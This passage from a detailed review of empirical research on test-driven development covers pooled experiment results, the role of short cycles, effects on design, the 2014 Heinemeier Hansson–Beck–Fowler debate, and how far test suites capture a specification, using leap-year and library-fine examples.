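The same problem seems to have affected the family of experiments, this time to TDD's disadvantage. The biggest loss under TDD was in the experiment labelled University 2, where students averaged 65.3 with ITL and 36.2 with TDD. The researchers also list scores by exercise, and there the same students average 65.3 on bowling and 36.2 on Mars Rover, with the same number of participants and the same spread. Unless this is a misprint, the only plausible explanation is that all of them used ITL for bowling and TDD for Mars Rover. At the other four universities that set both exercises, students scored between 23 and 56 points higher on bowling, so University 2's gap of 29 points could come entirely from the exercise.

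Pooling the other 11 experiments in the same way gives a loss of about 4.5 points under TDD, with an interval from roughly −11 to 2, and I² falls to about 40%. For the other seven universities alone, the average difference is almost exactly zero, with an interval of about 5 points either way. I therefore think the published 7-point loss is too high. I see no sign in this family of experiments that either method is better, at least among students.

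### Professionals lost more

The professionals scored about 10 points lower on average with TDD than with ITL, compared with about 6 for the students in the published analysis. The professionals still outscored the students with both methods. Santos and colleagues suggest that professionals may have firmer habits, which a short course can't replace, or that their scores had more room to drop because they were already better at ITL.

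This finding is tentative because it is based on only 59 professionals. The interval for their loss runs from −22.5 to 2.5 and overlaps heavily with the interval for students. Results also differed between the two betting companies, with a loss of 26.5 points at one and a gain of 17 at the other, though the company with the gain had only eight participants.

The researchers also gave participants a questionnaire about their experience. Professionals who knew more about unit testing and testing tools tended to lose more points under TDD, which fits the idea that old habits get in the way. But the largest estimate is hard to believe. Among the 17 professionals who answered one version of the questionnaire, each step up a four-level scale of experience with testing tools went with an additional loss of 39 points. That implies a difference of 117 points between the bottom and top of the scale,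 on a test marked out of 100. Among the 37 who answered the other version, the additional loss was about 7 points per step and wasn't statistically significant. Santos and colleagues present these analyses as exploratory, and a few unusual participants could easily have produced the larger figure.

### Quality or speed?

The family's "quality" score also combines how much participants finished with how well it worked, which a company would want to know separately. If one participant builds half the features perfectly before running out of time, and another builds them all but gets half wrong, both pass about half the hidden tests and receive the same score. Tosun and colleagues use nearly the same calculation, with assertions in place of tests, as their measure of productivity.

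So the family of experiments measures how much working software a beginner can deliver in two and a half hours. TDD's score would fall if it slowed people down but left their finished features just as reliable, or if they worked at full speed and made more mistakes. A company that cares mainly about defects might accept the first outcome but not the second, and the pooled result doesn't show which one occurred. Erdogmus and colleagues and Fucci and colleagues measured quality and speed separately, and neither team found a significant effect on either. With 24 and 34 participants, though, their experiments could easily have missed a moderate effect.

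Santos and colleagues limit their conclusions to beginners working on toy programs. Someone who learned TDD the same week may still be struggling with the method. The researchers also didn't check whether participants followed their assigned method, so some of the TDD group may have gone back to writing code first.

They propose two kinds of follow-up. One is to compare TDD experts with ITL experts. That would remove the problem of inexperience, but the experts, like the company teams, would have chosen their own method. The other is to train beginners in TDD for weeks or months before measuring them. Researchers could still assign people at random, but the training would take far more of a company's time than the short courses that persuaded these four companies to take part.

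## Does it matter that the test comes first?

Researchers who tried to isolate the effect of writing tests before code found no clear difference in quality or speed. Working in small, regular steps may matter more, but the best-known evidence for that is weaker than later papers suggest.

### Splitting TDD into four parts

In 2016, Fucci and colleagues tried to find out which part of TDD accounts for its effects. They used records from 39 professionals who had attended five-day workshops on unit testing and TDD at a Finnish security company and an Estonian online entertainment company. The participants worked alone on Mars Rover, bowling and MusicPhone, using ITL for some exercises and TDD for others. After dropping incomplete records, the researchers had 82 observations, each covering one person's work on one exercise.

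A plug-in called Besouro logged and timed what participants did in the editor, such as adding a method or running the tests. The researchers divided each log into cycles, each ending when all the tests passed, and the plug-in classified each cycle by its sequence of actions. If someone wrote a test for a bowling score, then wrote the `score` method and saw the test pass, the cycle was test-first, whereas writing `score` before its test made it test-last. A cycle counted as refactoring if, for example, the code lost some statements and the tests still passed.

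Suppose a participant completes five cycles lasting 3, 4, 5, 6 and 12 minutes, of which two are test-first and one is refactoring. The four measures are then:

| Part of TDD | How Fucci and colleagues computed it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Length of cycles | median duration | 5 minutes |
| Evenness of cycles | median distance from that median (lower is more even) | 1 minute |
| Order | share of cycles that are test-first | 40% |
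| Refactoring | share of cycles that are refactoring | 20% |

Someone who followed TDD perfectly and refactored after every new test would score only 50% on order, because each refactoring ends with a passing test run and so counts as a separate cycle. The median in the study was 33%.

### Short cycles went with better programs

Fucci and colleagues then looked for an equation that predicted quality from these measures. They started with all four and removed any that improved the prediction too little to justify a more complicated equation. Order dropped out, which left:

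quality = 77.7 − 0.34 × length − 0.43 × unevenness − 0.25 × refactoring

Quality is a score out of 100 on the features a participant tackled, the first two measures are in minutes, and refactoring is a percentage. All else being equal, someone whose typical cycle lasts 15 minutes should score 3.4 points lower than someone whose typical cycle lasts five. The gap reaches 14 points only when the longest typical cycle in the data, about 50 minutes, is compared with the average of eight minutes.

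The equation for productivity also dropped order and kept the same three measures, but only refactoring was statistically significant. In the quality equation, both length and refactoring were. Participants with short cycles also tended to have even ones, so the effects of length and evenness are hard to separate, and the researchers conclude that the two work together. The equations left more than 85% of the variation in each outcome unexplained.

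People who refactored more had less time for new features, so they unsurprisingly got less done, but their programs were also less correct. Fucci and colleagues suspect that many of the cycles the plug-in labelled "refactoring" also added untested code, because it couldn't reliably distinguish pure refactoring from refactoring mixed with new work. The exercises were also too short for the benefits of cleaner code to appear.

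### Did the short cycles cause the better results?

This was an observational analysis of data from an experiment. Workshop participants were told which method to use, but nobody assigned them a cycle length, and the researchers pooled the ITL and TDD sessions. They argue that the setting makes a causal reading somewhat more plausible than usual because participants were trying to follow a set method. Everyone also faced the same exercises and hidden tests. But the study doesn't show that a programmer who shortened their cycles would write better programs, and the researchers acknowledge that skill and motivation may have affected how people worked.

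Another problem is that they counted a cycle as finished only when every test passed, so a developer who spent half an hour hunting for a mistake would record a long one. Trouble with the program would then cause the long cycle, not the other way round.

The link between short cycles and high scores could also come from differences between the exercises, which the equation doesn't account for. The bowling exercise consisted of 13 small features, each with an example, whereas MusicPhone required extending an unfamiliar program, and F-Secure's developers scored much lower on MusicPhone. If bowling also led to shorter cycles, as seems likely, short cycles would go with high scores even if cycle length had no effect.

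The same flaw could hide a benefit of writing tests first. Before the researchers dropped incomplete records, all 37 attempts at MusicPhone, the hardest exercise, used TDD, while 24 of the 33 attempts at Mars Rover used ITL.

The sample is also small. The correlation between order and quality was 0.12, where 0 means no link and 1 a perfect one. With 82 observations, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.33. That range includes the correlation between shorter cycles and quality, which was about 0.25, so the data don't establish that order matters less than cycle length.

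Karac and Turhan overstate this study's findings when they cite it as showing that a steady rhythm of short cycles was "the primary reason" for better quality and productivity. Their practical advice is more modest. They suggest that programmers take small tasks in short, steady cycles and worry less about the order of tests and code, but keep writing tests first if it stops them from skipping tests. Fucci and colleagues don't recommend writing tests last either. They point out that their participants received fixed, complete requirements, and that writing a test first might help more when people are still working out what the program should do.

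Following TDD more closely doesn't reliably help either. In *Impact of process conformance on the effects of test-driven development* (2014), Fucci, Turhan and Oivo analysed 22 observations and found that how closely participants followed the TDD cycle didn't predict quality, productivity, number of tests or coverage. Fucci and colleagues did find a weak link between following the cycle and quality in their bowling experiment with 34 students. Both samples are too small to establish whether following the cycle more closely helps.

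The order in which people write tests and code may also differ from the order in which they think about them. Karac and Turhan describe a study in which researchers closely observed developers, using notes and audio recordings. Even when these developers wrote the test first, they had already thought about what the code should look like. Karac and Turhan half-seriously suggest calling this "code-driven testing". If most people work this way, TDD and ITL differ less than their names imply.

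### Comparing steps of equal size

Having both groups work in equally small steps is a more direct way to isolate the effect of writing tests first. In *Impact of test-driven development on productivity, code and tests*, Pancur and Ciglaric (2011) randomly assigned participants to TDD or to iterative test-last development (ITL) with very short cycles. They ran the experiments over two years at a university, with some people programming in pairs and others alone. They found no statistically significant difference in productivity, code complexity, branch coverage, mutation score or the pass rate on acceptance tests, which check whether the program meets its requirements.

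The estimates slightly favoured TDD, and Pancur and Ciglaric call its benefits "small and thus in practice relatively unimportant". That fits the estimates, but the experiments don't rule out a larger benefit. For productivity, the choice of method accounted for about 1% of the variation between participants, and the upper end of the 95% interval corresponds to about 12%.

Pancur and Ciglaric also suggested that TDD may have done better in earlier experiments because its users worked in smaller steps. In most experiments, the comparison group used a test-last process with large steps, close to waterfall development. Karac and Turhan add that some comparison groups wrote no tests at all.

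Other evidence fits this explanation. The meta-analysis by Rafique and Misic, as Fucci and colleagues summarise it, found better quality with TDD than with a waterfall approach, but slightly worse quality than with ITL in the academic studies. The IBM comparison also fits, because the older drivers had few unit tests.

Still, nobody has shown how much of TDD's earlier advantage came from weak comparisons. To do that, researchers would have to repeat the early experiments with the same participants and exercises but a better comparison group. Fucci and colleagues describe the explanation as speculation, as do Karac and Turhan. However, *Why Research on Test-Driven Development is Inconclusive?* (Ghafari, Gross and colleagues, 2020) cites the same paper for the claim that research "has shown" it.

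### Who divides up the task?

Small steps require someone to break the task down. *The role of slicing in test-driven development* (Dieste, Tosun and colleagues, 2024) describes each TDD cycle as handling one slice of the requirements. In one example, a programmer writes a function that returns the larger of two numbers. The first test uses 2 and 1 to represent every case in which the first number is larger, and the second uses 3 and 4 to represent all the remaining cases. In a longer example, a programmer builds whole-number division in nine cycles. The first cycle handles only 2 divided by 2, by returning a fixed answer, and the fourth introduces a general loop.

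Dieste and colleagues note that Beck gives no clear directions on which tests to write, so beginners have to work out for themselves how to divide a task into good slices. *A Controlled Experiment with Novice Developers on the Impact of Task Description* (2021) measured the effect of dividing the task for them. Each of 48 graduate students used TDD on two exercises, one presented as a list of sub-tasks and the other as a general description. Quality was significantly better with the list, with a medium to large effect.

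This is better evidence for small steps than the 2016 equation, because the researchers controlled the descriptions and each student worked with both kinds. But besides shortening the steps, a detailed list tells people what the program must do, including things they might otherwise forget, so some of the gain may come from a clearer specification.

The experiment also can't show whether the list helps TDD users in particular, because everyone used TDD. Santos and colleagues' results hint that the benefit isn't specific to TDD. Programmers did better on the bowling exercise than on Mars Rover, which had less detailed instructions, and the gap was similar with either method. The two exercises differ in other ways, but neither study suggests that programmers need to write the test first to benefit from a well-divided task.

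### Why the studies keep disagreeing

Ghafari and colleagues examined nine earlier reviews and a selection of individual studies published between 2009 and 2020. They identify several reasons for the conflicting results:

- **Definitions.** Many researchers reduce TDD to writing tests first. Some measure refactoring and others ignore it, and it is often unclear how strictly participants followed the method. Some developers design the program beforehand, while others let the tests drive the whole design.
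- **Participants.** Of the 14 studies that Ghafari and colleagues sorted by experience, 12 involved people with less than six months of TDD, and in five of those it was less than a week.
- **Tasks.** Ten of 12 studies used artificial exercises, and 12 of 14 mainly involved writing new programs. Researchers have paid little attention to fixing bugs or reorganising large programs with TDD. (The count of new programs is slightly too high, since it includes the 2016 study by Fucci and colleagues, where 30 of the 82 observations came from extending MusicPhone.)
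- **Comparisons.** Six studies used ITL, while others used a test-last method with no specified step size or let people work however they liked.
- **Duration.** Few researchers follow a program long enough to see what it costs to maintain. One exception covered eight years of work on a financial product, during which the tests grew much faster than the program itself and needed regular cleaning up.

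Company studies and experiments differ on nearly all of these points at once, which helps to explain why they disagree. The list doesn't show how much each point matters. Weak comparison groups make TDD look better than it is, while beginners and short exercises probably make it look worse, so better studies could move the overall result in either direction.

### Would months of practice change the result?

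Supporters of TDD can reply that experiments mostly test people who haven't learned it properly. Ghafari and colleagues accept that the benefits seem to appear only after people have first put time into it.

Experts practise TDD differently from beginners. In *The Effect of Experience on the Test-Driven Development Process*, Müller and Höfer had seven professionals and 18 students program the controls of a lift. The professionals had used TDD for 3.4 years on average, whereas the students had just learned it. The researchers excluded the seven students who didn't finish within eight hours. Compared with the other 11, the professionals followed the rules of TDD more closely, had shorter cycles and wrote tests with higher coverage. Müller and Höfer conclude that results from beginners don't easily generalise.

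That is a good reason to be cautious about the experiments, but it isn't evidence that TDD works better once people master it. The experts had also programmed in industry for about seven years, and nobody compared them with equally experienced users of ITL.

*Studying Test-driven Development and its Retainment Over a Six-month Time Span* (Baldassarre, Caivano and colleagues, 2021) followed 30 students through four sessions. In the first session the students worked however they preferred, and in the second, after learning TDD, they used it. The following May they did one session in their own way and another with TDD. The table gives average scores. Productivity is the share of hidden assertions passed, and the last two columns describe the students' own tests.

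| Session | Method | Exercises | Quality | Productivity | Assertions written | Mutation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2016 | own way | bowling, Mars Rover | 59.4 | 34.1 | 4.9 | 32.0 |
| December 2016 | TDD | Game of Life, spreadsheet | 63.1 | 32.5 | 7.8 | 32.1 |
| 3 May 2017 | own way | Game of Life, spreadsheet | 63.1 | 31.0 | 7.9 | 32.0 |
| 4 May 2017 | TDD | bowling, Mars Rover | 58.5 | 38.0 | 10.1 | 48.5 |

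Each student did one of the two exercises in each session and all four by the end. Neither quality nor productivity differed significantly between sessions. Baldassarre and colleagues conclude that the students retained TDD, and that TDD leads people to write more tests and catch more faults with them.

Whether students wrote more tests with TDD depends on which sessions are compared. On bowling and Mars Rover, they wrote about twice as many assertions with TDD in May as they had in their own way in November. By May they had also taken more courses, including one on software quality. On the other two exercises, where the TDD session came first, the number of assertions was almost the same with both methods. Perhaps learning TDD improved the students' testing even when they weren't using it, as the researchers suggest, or perhaps they became better at testing during the year.

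The study doesn't refute the supporters' reply, because it tested whether students remembered TDD, not the effects of months of practice. The two TDD sessions were about five months apart, and the students took their ordinary courses in between. In both sessions, the median share of test-first cycles was only 19%. *A Longitudinal Cohort Study on the Retainment of Test-Driven Development* (2018), the first report on this group, raises the possibility that researchers "might not be looking long enough" for the effects to appear.

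The students' cycles became significantly more even, and the median length fell from 4.3 to 2.5 minutes, though that drop could be due to chance. Quality didn't clearly improve, but this is very weak evidence against short, steady cycles. The 2016 equation predicts a gain of only one to three points from changes of this size, which is too little to detect among 30 students.

Two longer studies of professionals, which Baldassarre and colleagues summarise, support part of the reply. In one, Latorre had 30 developers build a complex system with TDD for a month. After a short practice session, they followed the cycle 80 to 90% of the time, far more closely than the students did. Only the most experienced developers were as productive as with their traditional method, and the junior ones said refactoring and design decisions held them back. Experience therefore seems to reduce the productivity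 lost to TDD, but it made no difference to quality, since developers at every level delivered correct software.

Researchers interviewed eight members of a Nokia-Siemens Network team that had used TDD for three years. The team members believed TDD had improved their code and that greater confidence in the code had made them more productive, but they found TDD unsuitable for fixing bugs that were hard to reproduce. They had certainly practised TDD for long enough, but the study had no comparison team and relied on their own impressions.

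## Does test-driven development lead to better design?

Researchers have found no consistent improvement in design from TDD. When they did find a gain, it was usually that individual functions or classes were simpler, and the connections between them were often the same or worse. Very few studies measured whether the code was easier to change later.

### Why tests might improve design

Advocates give two reasons. The first is that a test has to call the code it checks. A function that only runs with a live database is awkward to test, so a programmer who starts from the test has a reason to write small units with few dependencies. *How testability can help* (tomstu.art) argues that a test gives the code a second user besides the program itself, and that ease of testing is a practical proxy for qualities like modularity that are harder to see.

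The second reason is that tests make refactoring easier. InfoQ's *Examining the 'TDD is Dead' Controversy* (2014) quotes Robert Martin, who counts decoupling among the "debatable" benefits of TDD. He thinks it is beyond debate that programmers with a fast test suite they trust can clean up code without fear. A good suite written after the code would give the same benefit, though.

Suppose a library charges 20 cents a day for late books, up to a limit of $10. A programmer writes this function, where `database`, `clock` and `email` are other parts of the program:

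```python
def send_fine(loan_id):
    loan = database.load(loan_id)
    days = (clock.today() - loan.due).days
    if days <= 0:
        return
    fine = days * 0.20
    if fine > 10:
        fine = 10
    email.send(loan.member, f"You owe ${fine:.2f}")
```

Its cyclomatic complexity is 3, because each `if` adds one path. It has three couplings, one to each of the other parts. Its cohesion is low, because it looks up a loan, works out a fine and writes to a member, which are separate jobs. To test the $10 limit, the programmer needs a loan in the database, a known date and some way to catch the email. Someone who began with the test would probably rather check that `fine_for(60)` equals 10, and so would write a separate function:

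```python
def fine_for(days_late):
    if days_late <= 0:
        return 0
    if days_late > 50:
        return 10
    return days_late * 0.20

def send_fine(loan_id):
    loan = database.load(loan_id)
    fine = fine_for((clock.today() - loan.due).days)
    if fine > 0:
        email.send(loan.member, f"You owe ${fine:.2f}")
```

Now `fine_for` does one job and depends on nothing else. If the library changes its rates, the programmer can edit that function and then test it in a fraction of a second. Most programmers would call this an improvement, but the numbers are mixed. Average complexity per function fell from 3 to 2.5, but total complexity rose from 3 to 5, and `send_fine` now depends on four other parts.

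### What researchers found in the code

Turhan and colleagues found a similar pattern in their 2010 review. TDD tended to produce simpler methods and classes but more complex packages and projects. (A class bundles data with the functions that use it, called methods, and a package is a group of classes.) Coupling and cohesion were often worse with TDD.

Fourteen of the trials they reviewed had measured internal quality:

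| | Better with TDD | Worse | Mixed | No clear difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 14 trials | 5 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| The 9 more rigorous trials | 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 |

Three of the five favourable results came from industrial projects, and only one of those three met the reviewers' standard for rigour. The reviewers add that differences in skill, experience or motivation could explain the results in either direction.

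*Does Test-Driven Development Really Improve Software Design Quality?* (Janzen and Saiedian, 2008) tests advocates' claim that TDD makes code simpler, more cohesive and less coupled. The study followed developers at a company over time and included further case studies, some with students. According to the review *Effects of Test-Driven Development*, the company's TDD developers wrote smaller classes with fewer complex methods, though several of the other case studies didn't show smaller classes. Coupling was higher with TDD, and cohesion was better in some cases and worse in others. So the study supports the claim that TDD makes code simpler, with exceptions, but not that it makes code less coupled or reliably more cohesive.

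The clearest result against TDD concerns cohesion. *A Comparative Case Study on the Impact of Test-Driven Development* (Siniaalto and Abrahamsson, 2007) compared three student teams that each spent nine weeks building a real product for a customer. Two teams, of four and five people, used iterative test-last development (ITL), and a team of four used TDD. The products had between 5,800 and 7,700 lines of code. The study measured cohesion by how much the methods of each class use the same data, on a scale from 0 (perfect) to 1 (almost none).

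The TDD project had clearly the worst cohesion of the three. Its cohesion scores also varied least from class to class, so a few odd classes can't explain the result. Coupling was low in all three projects and slightly lower with TDD, and the projects didn't differ noticeably on four other measures of structure. The TDD team's tests covered significantly more of the code.

Because only one team used TDD, the study can't separate the effect of the method from the effect of who was on the team. Everyone on the ITL teams had some industry programming experience, but only one member of the TDD team did. Siniaalto and Abrahamsson acknowledge that inexperience may have caused the poor cohesion, and conclude only that TDD doesn't automatically produce cohesive code.

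They also describe an earlier study in which Müller compared five TDD systems with three conventional open-source ones. The usual measures of structure showed no effect. Müller then devised a measure of how far the values that a method assigns can be controlled from outside. The TDD systems had more methods in which all of these values could be controlled this way. That is roughly what the first mechanism predicts, since a test has to control such values. It shows that the TDD code was easier to test, but not necessarily that it was better designed.

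*An experimental evaluation of test driven development vs. test-last development* (Munir, Wnuk and colleagues, 2014) reports a controlled experiment with professional Java developers. TDD and test-last development didn't differ significantly in cyclomatic complexity, branch coverage, acceptance tests passed or either of two measures of productivity. TDD did significantly better on static analysis, in which a tool scans the code for likely problems without running it. That is mildly encouraging, but it was one favourable result among six kinds of outcome. If TDD had no effect, six independent comparisons at the usual 5% threshold would still produce at least one significant result about a quarter of the time. Most of the developers preferred test-last, which they found easier to learn.

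### What the metrics miss

These measures describe the structure of the code, and a design can score well on them and still be hard to work with. Splitting a long function into ten pieces lowers the average complexity even if the reader has to jump between ten places to follow it. A high coupling score can also be harmless, because some good designs connect many classes. None of these measures can show whether the programmer put the boundaries where future changes will need them.

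Counts of paths or dependencies also ignore names and readability, which matter to the people who work on the code. In *Causal Factors, Benefits and Challenges of Test-Driven Development* (2021), practitioners unanimously said that TDD had improved their code. They said that writing tests first led them to choose more meaningful names, and that smaller pieces and greater confidence made them more willing to refactor. These are the opinions of people who already used TDD. Greater willingness to refactor also doesn't prove that the program is better, since in the 2016 analysis by Fucci and colleagues, more refactoring was associated with lower quality.

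The most direct way to measure design is to time people making changes to the code. *Effects of Test-Driven Development* found only one study focused on this, Dogša and Batič's 2011 comparison of one TDD project with two others. The TDD team spent three to four thousand more hours on development in a project of about six months. Over the next nine months, it spent less time on change requests than the others and was quickly making up the difference, but it was still several thousand hours behind when the observation ended.

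### The 2014 dispute

While researchers were finding that TDD had little effect on design, David Heinemeier Hansson, who created the popular web framework Ruby on Rails, argued that it was harmful. In *TDD is dead. Long live testing* (2014), he wrote that he had learned a lot from TDD but kept giving it up "when it started hurting my designs".

His complaint was mainly about isolation. Unit tests are supposed to be fast, and databases, files and web browsers are slow, so programmers put extra layers between their own code and these things. During a test, they replace the slow parts with mocks, which are objects that imitate the real ones. In the library example, a programmer might wrap the database, the clock and the email system in replaceable objects just to test `send_fine` without them. Heinemeier Hansson thought the result was often a needlessly complicated set of intermediate objects.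 He preferred to let his tests use the real database and to rely more on tests of the whole system. He had no objection to automated tests as such.

Kent Beck and the software writer Martin Fowler then discussed the charge with him in five recorded conversations, which Fowler (2014) summarised in *Is TDD Dead?*. The example was a Rails application that the programmer Jim Weirich had restructured to separate its business rules from the framework. Heinemeier Hansson argued that 10 lines are easier to understand and change than 60, and that someone has to keep the extra layers consistent with one another.

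Beck replied that blaming TDD for such a design was like driving a car to a bad place and blaming the car. He said extra layers are useful in some situations, and the programmer has to judge whether they are worthwhile. Fowler thought the cause was the desire for isolation rather than TDD. Heinemeier Hansson answered that people wanted isolation because of TDD, since the other reasons they gave, such as swapping a web service for in-memory data, were unrealistic. Beck partly agreed, saying that a web service and in-memory data fail in different ways, so code that treats them as interchangeable is less decoupled than it looks.

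They also disagreed about what it means when code is hard to test. To Beck, it's a sign that the programmer needs a better design idea. His example was a compiler, which translates source code for the machine to run. Splitting off its first stage, which works out the structure of the source code, makes the compiler easier to test and improves its design. Heinemeier Hansson called Beck's view "faith-based TDD", because in his experience there was sometimes no design that was both good and easy to test, and he had wasted time looking for one. Martin, by contrast, defended Weirich's restructuring in Clean Coder's *Design Damage* (2014), citing Weirich's own reason that the default Rails structure doesn't suit applications as they grow.

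None of them had measurements to settle the matter, and Heinemeier Hansson said there were no good public examples of real applications to argue over. Beck offered JUnit, which he and Gamma had built strictly test-first, but conceded that its clear interfaces made it an ideal case for TDD. The earlier finding that TDD code was simpler in its parts but more complex overall fits Heinemeier Hansson's complaint. It doesn't prove him right, because counting connections doesn't show whether a layer is useful.

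The disagreement was narrower than his title suggests. All three valued automated tests and thought TDD suited some work. Beck even accepted that TDD puts pressure on a design. He rarely used mocks himself because he worried that they made refactoring harder, which would undermine the second mechanism. A test that checks that `send_fine` calls `database.load` exactly once will fail when a programmer reorganises the function, even if every member still gets the right email.

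### The upkeep of tests

Tests are also code that someone has to maintain. In the Microsoft projects covered by *Effects of Test-Driven Development*, teams wrote between 0.39 and 0.89 lines of test code for every line of program code, and the IBM team wrote about 0.48. When the program's intended behaviour changes, programmers have to update the affected tests too.

This burden can grow over time, which short experiments can't detect. In an eight-year financial project that Ghafari and colleagues describe, the tests outgrew the program so much that the developers needed to decide which ones mattered most, as well as clean them up. Sundelin and colleagues, who studied the project, had nothing to compare it with, so their findings don't show that TDD causes more growth than other ways of testing, or that the tests weren't worth the effort.

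Heinemeier Hansson raised the same issue in 2014. He said that writing no line of code without a failing test can lead to four lines of test for every line of program, so every change in behaviour means changing more code. Beck thought the ratio was a poor guide. He had seen a colleague write a compiler with four lines of test per line of code, which was reasonable because the parts of a compiler depend heavily on one another. Fowler's rule of thumb is that a team has too few tests if it can't change the code confidently, and too many if changing the tests feels like more work than changing the code.

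Beck also suggested deleting any test that adds no coverage, unless it helps to explain the code. Following that rule literally is risky. In the leap-year example, the test for 2024 adds no coverage because it runs the same lines as the test for 2023, but it's the only test that would fail if someone changed the final 4 to a 5. Mutation score is a better guide to which tests a team can safely delete.

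### Tests of behaviour don't specify design

Both versions of the library program send the same emails, so both pass a test that creates a loan 60 days overdue and expects a message asking for $10. The test gives no reason to prefer the better-organised version. Unit tests constrain the design slightly more, because a test that calls `fine_for(60)` requires a function with that name. But a programmer could add that function, leave the original `send_fine` unchanged, and pass every test even though the library's rates are now written in two places.

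*Does Pass Rate Tell the Whole Story?* (2026) found only a weak link between whether AI models' fixes passed benchmark tests and whether they followed the design constraints of the projects concerned. Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one, was never higher than 0.11. Many fixes passed the tests but broke a constraint that the tests didn't cover, such as a required security check or the project's rules for handling errors.

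If TDD improves a design, then, it has to do so through the programmer, who must notice that a test is awkward to write, think of a better structure and take the time to refactor. Fowler said in 2014 that TDD pushes inexperienced developers towards small pieces, but that they typically refactor too little and end up with weaker designs. Latorre's study of professionals also suggests that skill matters. Ghafari and colleagues report that the junior developers in that study had to revise their design choices more often than the skilled ones.

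## How much of a specification does a test suite capture?

A test suite defines what a program must do only for the tested inputs, which are usually a tiny share of all the inputs a specification must cover. The leap-year function is small enough that we can count exactly how much its four tests leave undefined.

### What four tests leave open

A leap-year function returns true or false for each of the 400 years from 1801 to 2200, so there are 2^400 possible functions, and only one is correct. Each test fixes the result for one year, which halves the number of functions that pass. Tests for 1900, 2000, 2023 and 2024 still leave 2^396 passing functions, a number with 120 digits.

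Here are two of the wrong ones:

- **The 1900 shortcut**, `year % 4 == 0 and year != 1900`, is wrong in two years, 2100 and 2200.
- **The two-year list**, `year in (2000, 2024)`, is wrong in 95 years, because it misses every other leap year.

Both are false passes, meaning wrong programs that the tests accept. Adding tests for 20 more years picked at random would expose the two-year list more than 99% of the time, but the 1900 shortcut only about 10% of the time. Tests are much better at catching programs that are wrong on many inputs than programs that are wrong on only a few. A single test for 2100 would catch the shortcut, but the programmer would think of it only if they knew that century years are special.

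Ruling out every wrong function requires all 400 tests, one for each year. Running 400 tests is feasible, but a function that takes two 32-bit integers has 2^64 possible inputs. Testing them all would take more than 580 years at a billion tests per second.

### Where the general rule comes from

Testers get around this by assuming that a program treats certain inputs alike. In equivalence partitioning, a standard technique, the tester divides the inputs into classes and tests one example from each. The calendar rule creates four classes: 300 years that aren't divisible by 4, 96 ordinary leap years, three century years that aren't leap years (1900, 2100 and 2200), and the year 2000. The four tests cover one year from each class. If a function must give the same answer throughout each class, there are only 2^4 = 16 possible functions, and only one of them passes all four tests.

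So the four tests are a complete specification for anyone who already knows the four classes. But the classes come from the calendar, and a program can pass the tests without following them. The 1900 shortcut does this by treating 1900 differently from 2100, although both belong to the same class. Preferring the simplest program that passes doesn't help, because the shortcut is simpler than the correct rule. The general rule has to come from elsewhere, such as the programmer's knowledge, a sentence of prose or the function's name. Property-based tests and proofs can state such a rule directly, but someone still has to supply it.

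### Right programs that fail

Tests can also produce false fails, where correct code fails because the tests require something the specification doesn't. A correct leap-year function fails all four tests if its author named it `leap_year` instead of `is_leap`. It also fails if the person who wrote the tests wrongly believed that 1900 was a leap year.

*Relevant information in TDD experiment reporting* shows how much such details can matter. Its authors went back to the F-Secure developers' programs for Mars Rover, written with ITL, and bowling, written with TDD. The participants had received a template with the expected names, but some departed from it. One wrote `getfirstThrowValue` where the hidden tests called `getThrow1`. Two researchers independently scored every program three times: as delivered, after small repairs such as correcting names, and after larger changes that gave credit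 for valid designs the test writers hadn't foreseen. One researcher's average quality scores were:

| Treatment of the code | Mars Rover (ITL) | Bowling (TDD) |
|---|---|---|
| As delivered | 27.6 | 77.1 |
| Small repairs | 63.7 | 85.7 |
| Larger changes | 73.4 | 89.5 |

The other researcher's averages were within five points of these. Some of the increase came from fixing minor bugs, such as missing starting values, rather than from removing false fails. Still, the Mars Rover programs gained 46 points from the changes and lost only 27 to the remaining faults. The choice of treatment also changed the apparent benefit of TDD from 50 points to 16.

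### Two test suites for the same programs

If a test suite captured the specification, two careful suites for the same exercise would give a program roughly the same score. Dieste, Uyaguari and colleagues (2021), in *Test cases as a measurement instrument in experimentation*, checked this with programs written by 17 professionals at one company and 20 at another. Everyone used a test-last method (ITL) in the first session and TDD in the second. Participants were randomly assigned to start with either the Mars Rover or the bowling exercise and did the other one second, so both methods were used on both exercises.

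The researchers scored each program with two suites. They took the "ad hoc" suite from earlier experiments, whose authors had relied on their own judgement. They built the other by equivalence partitioning. On correct programs, the suites looked almost interchangeable:

| Exercise | Suite | Assertions | Statement coverage | Branch coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mars Rover | ad hoc | 89 | 100% | 88.1% |
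| Mars Rover | partitioning | 32 | 100% | 94.4% |
| Bowling | ad hoc | 55 | 100% | 100% |
| Bowling | partitioning | 72 | 96.5% | 94.4% |

On a 100-point scale, programs scored an average of 33 points higher on the ad hoc suite than on the other, and only three of the 74 programs scored about the same on both. Dieste and colleagues estimate that two scores for the same code can differ by about 60 points in either direction.

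The correlation between the two quality scores was 0.41 at the smaller company and 0.72 at the larger one. Correlation measures whether programs that score well on one suite also score well on the other, so even the higher figure is possible if scores on one suite were always much lower.

The choice of test suite also changed the experiments' results. In this table, a positive number means a higher quality score for Mars Rover than for bowling, or for TDD than for ITL. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

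| Company | Comparison | Ad hoc suite | Partitioning suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 professionals | Mars Rover against bowling | −24.5* | +21.0* |
| 17 professionals | TDD against ITL | −15.9 | −6.3 |
| 20 professionals | Mars Rover against bowling | not significant | +18.9* |
| 20 professionals | TDD against ITL | +14.1 | +6.9 |

At the smaller company, Mars Rover programs were significantly worse than bowling programs according to one suite and significantly better according to the other. The difference between TDD and ITL had the same sign under both suites at each company, which Dieste and colleagues find reassuring. This is only mildly reassuring, because the sign differed between the companies, none of the four differences was significant, and the estimates were less than half as large with the partitioning suite.

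Dieste and colleagues trace the disagreement to how people choose tests. People who write ad hoc suites tend to test an important requirement several times. Those tests pass or fail together, so one mistake can lose a program many marks. Equivalence partitioning puts more weight on invalid inputs, such as a bowling throw that knocks down 11 pins, and most programmers ignore these. When the researchers ran the partitioning suite on bowling programs whose true productivity score they knew, no program scored above 40%.

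Those reference programs were based on the work of the strongest participants, who had probably overlooked invalid inputs too. So the suites set partly different requirements for a correct bowling program, which neither coverage nor the correlation would have revealed.

### What this means for the TDD experiments

A biased suite distorts the comparison less when people use each method equally often on both exercises, because the bias then affects both methods. When they use each method on a different exercise, as at F-Secure, the bias can determine which method scores higher. In the follow-up, TDD scored 21.9 points above ITL with the ad hoc suite and 12.8 points below it with the partitioning suite, and both differences were statistically significant.

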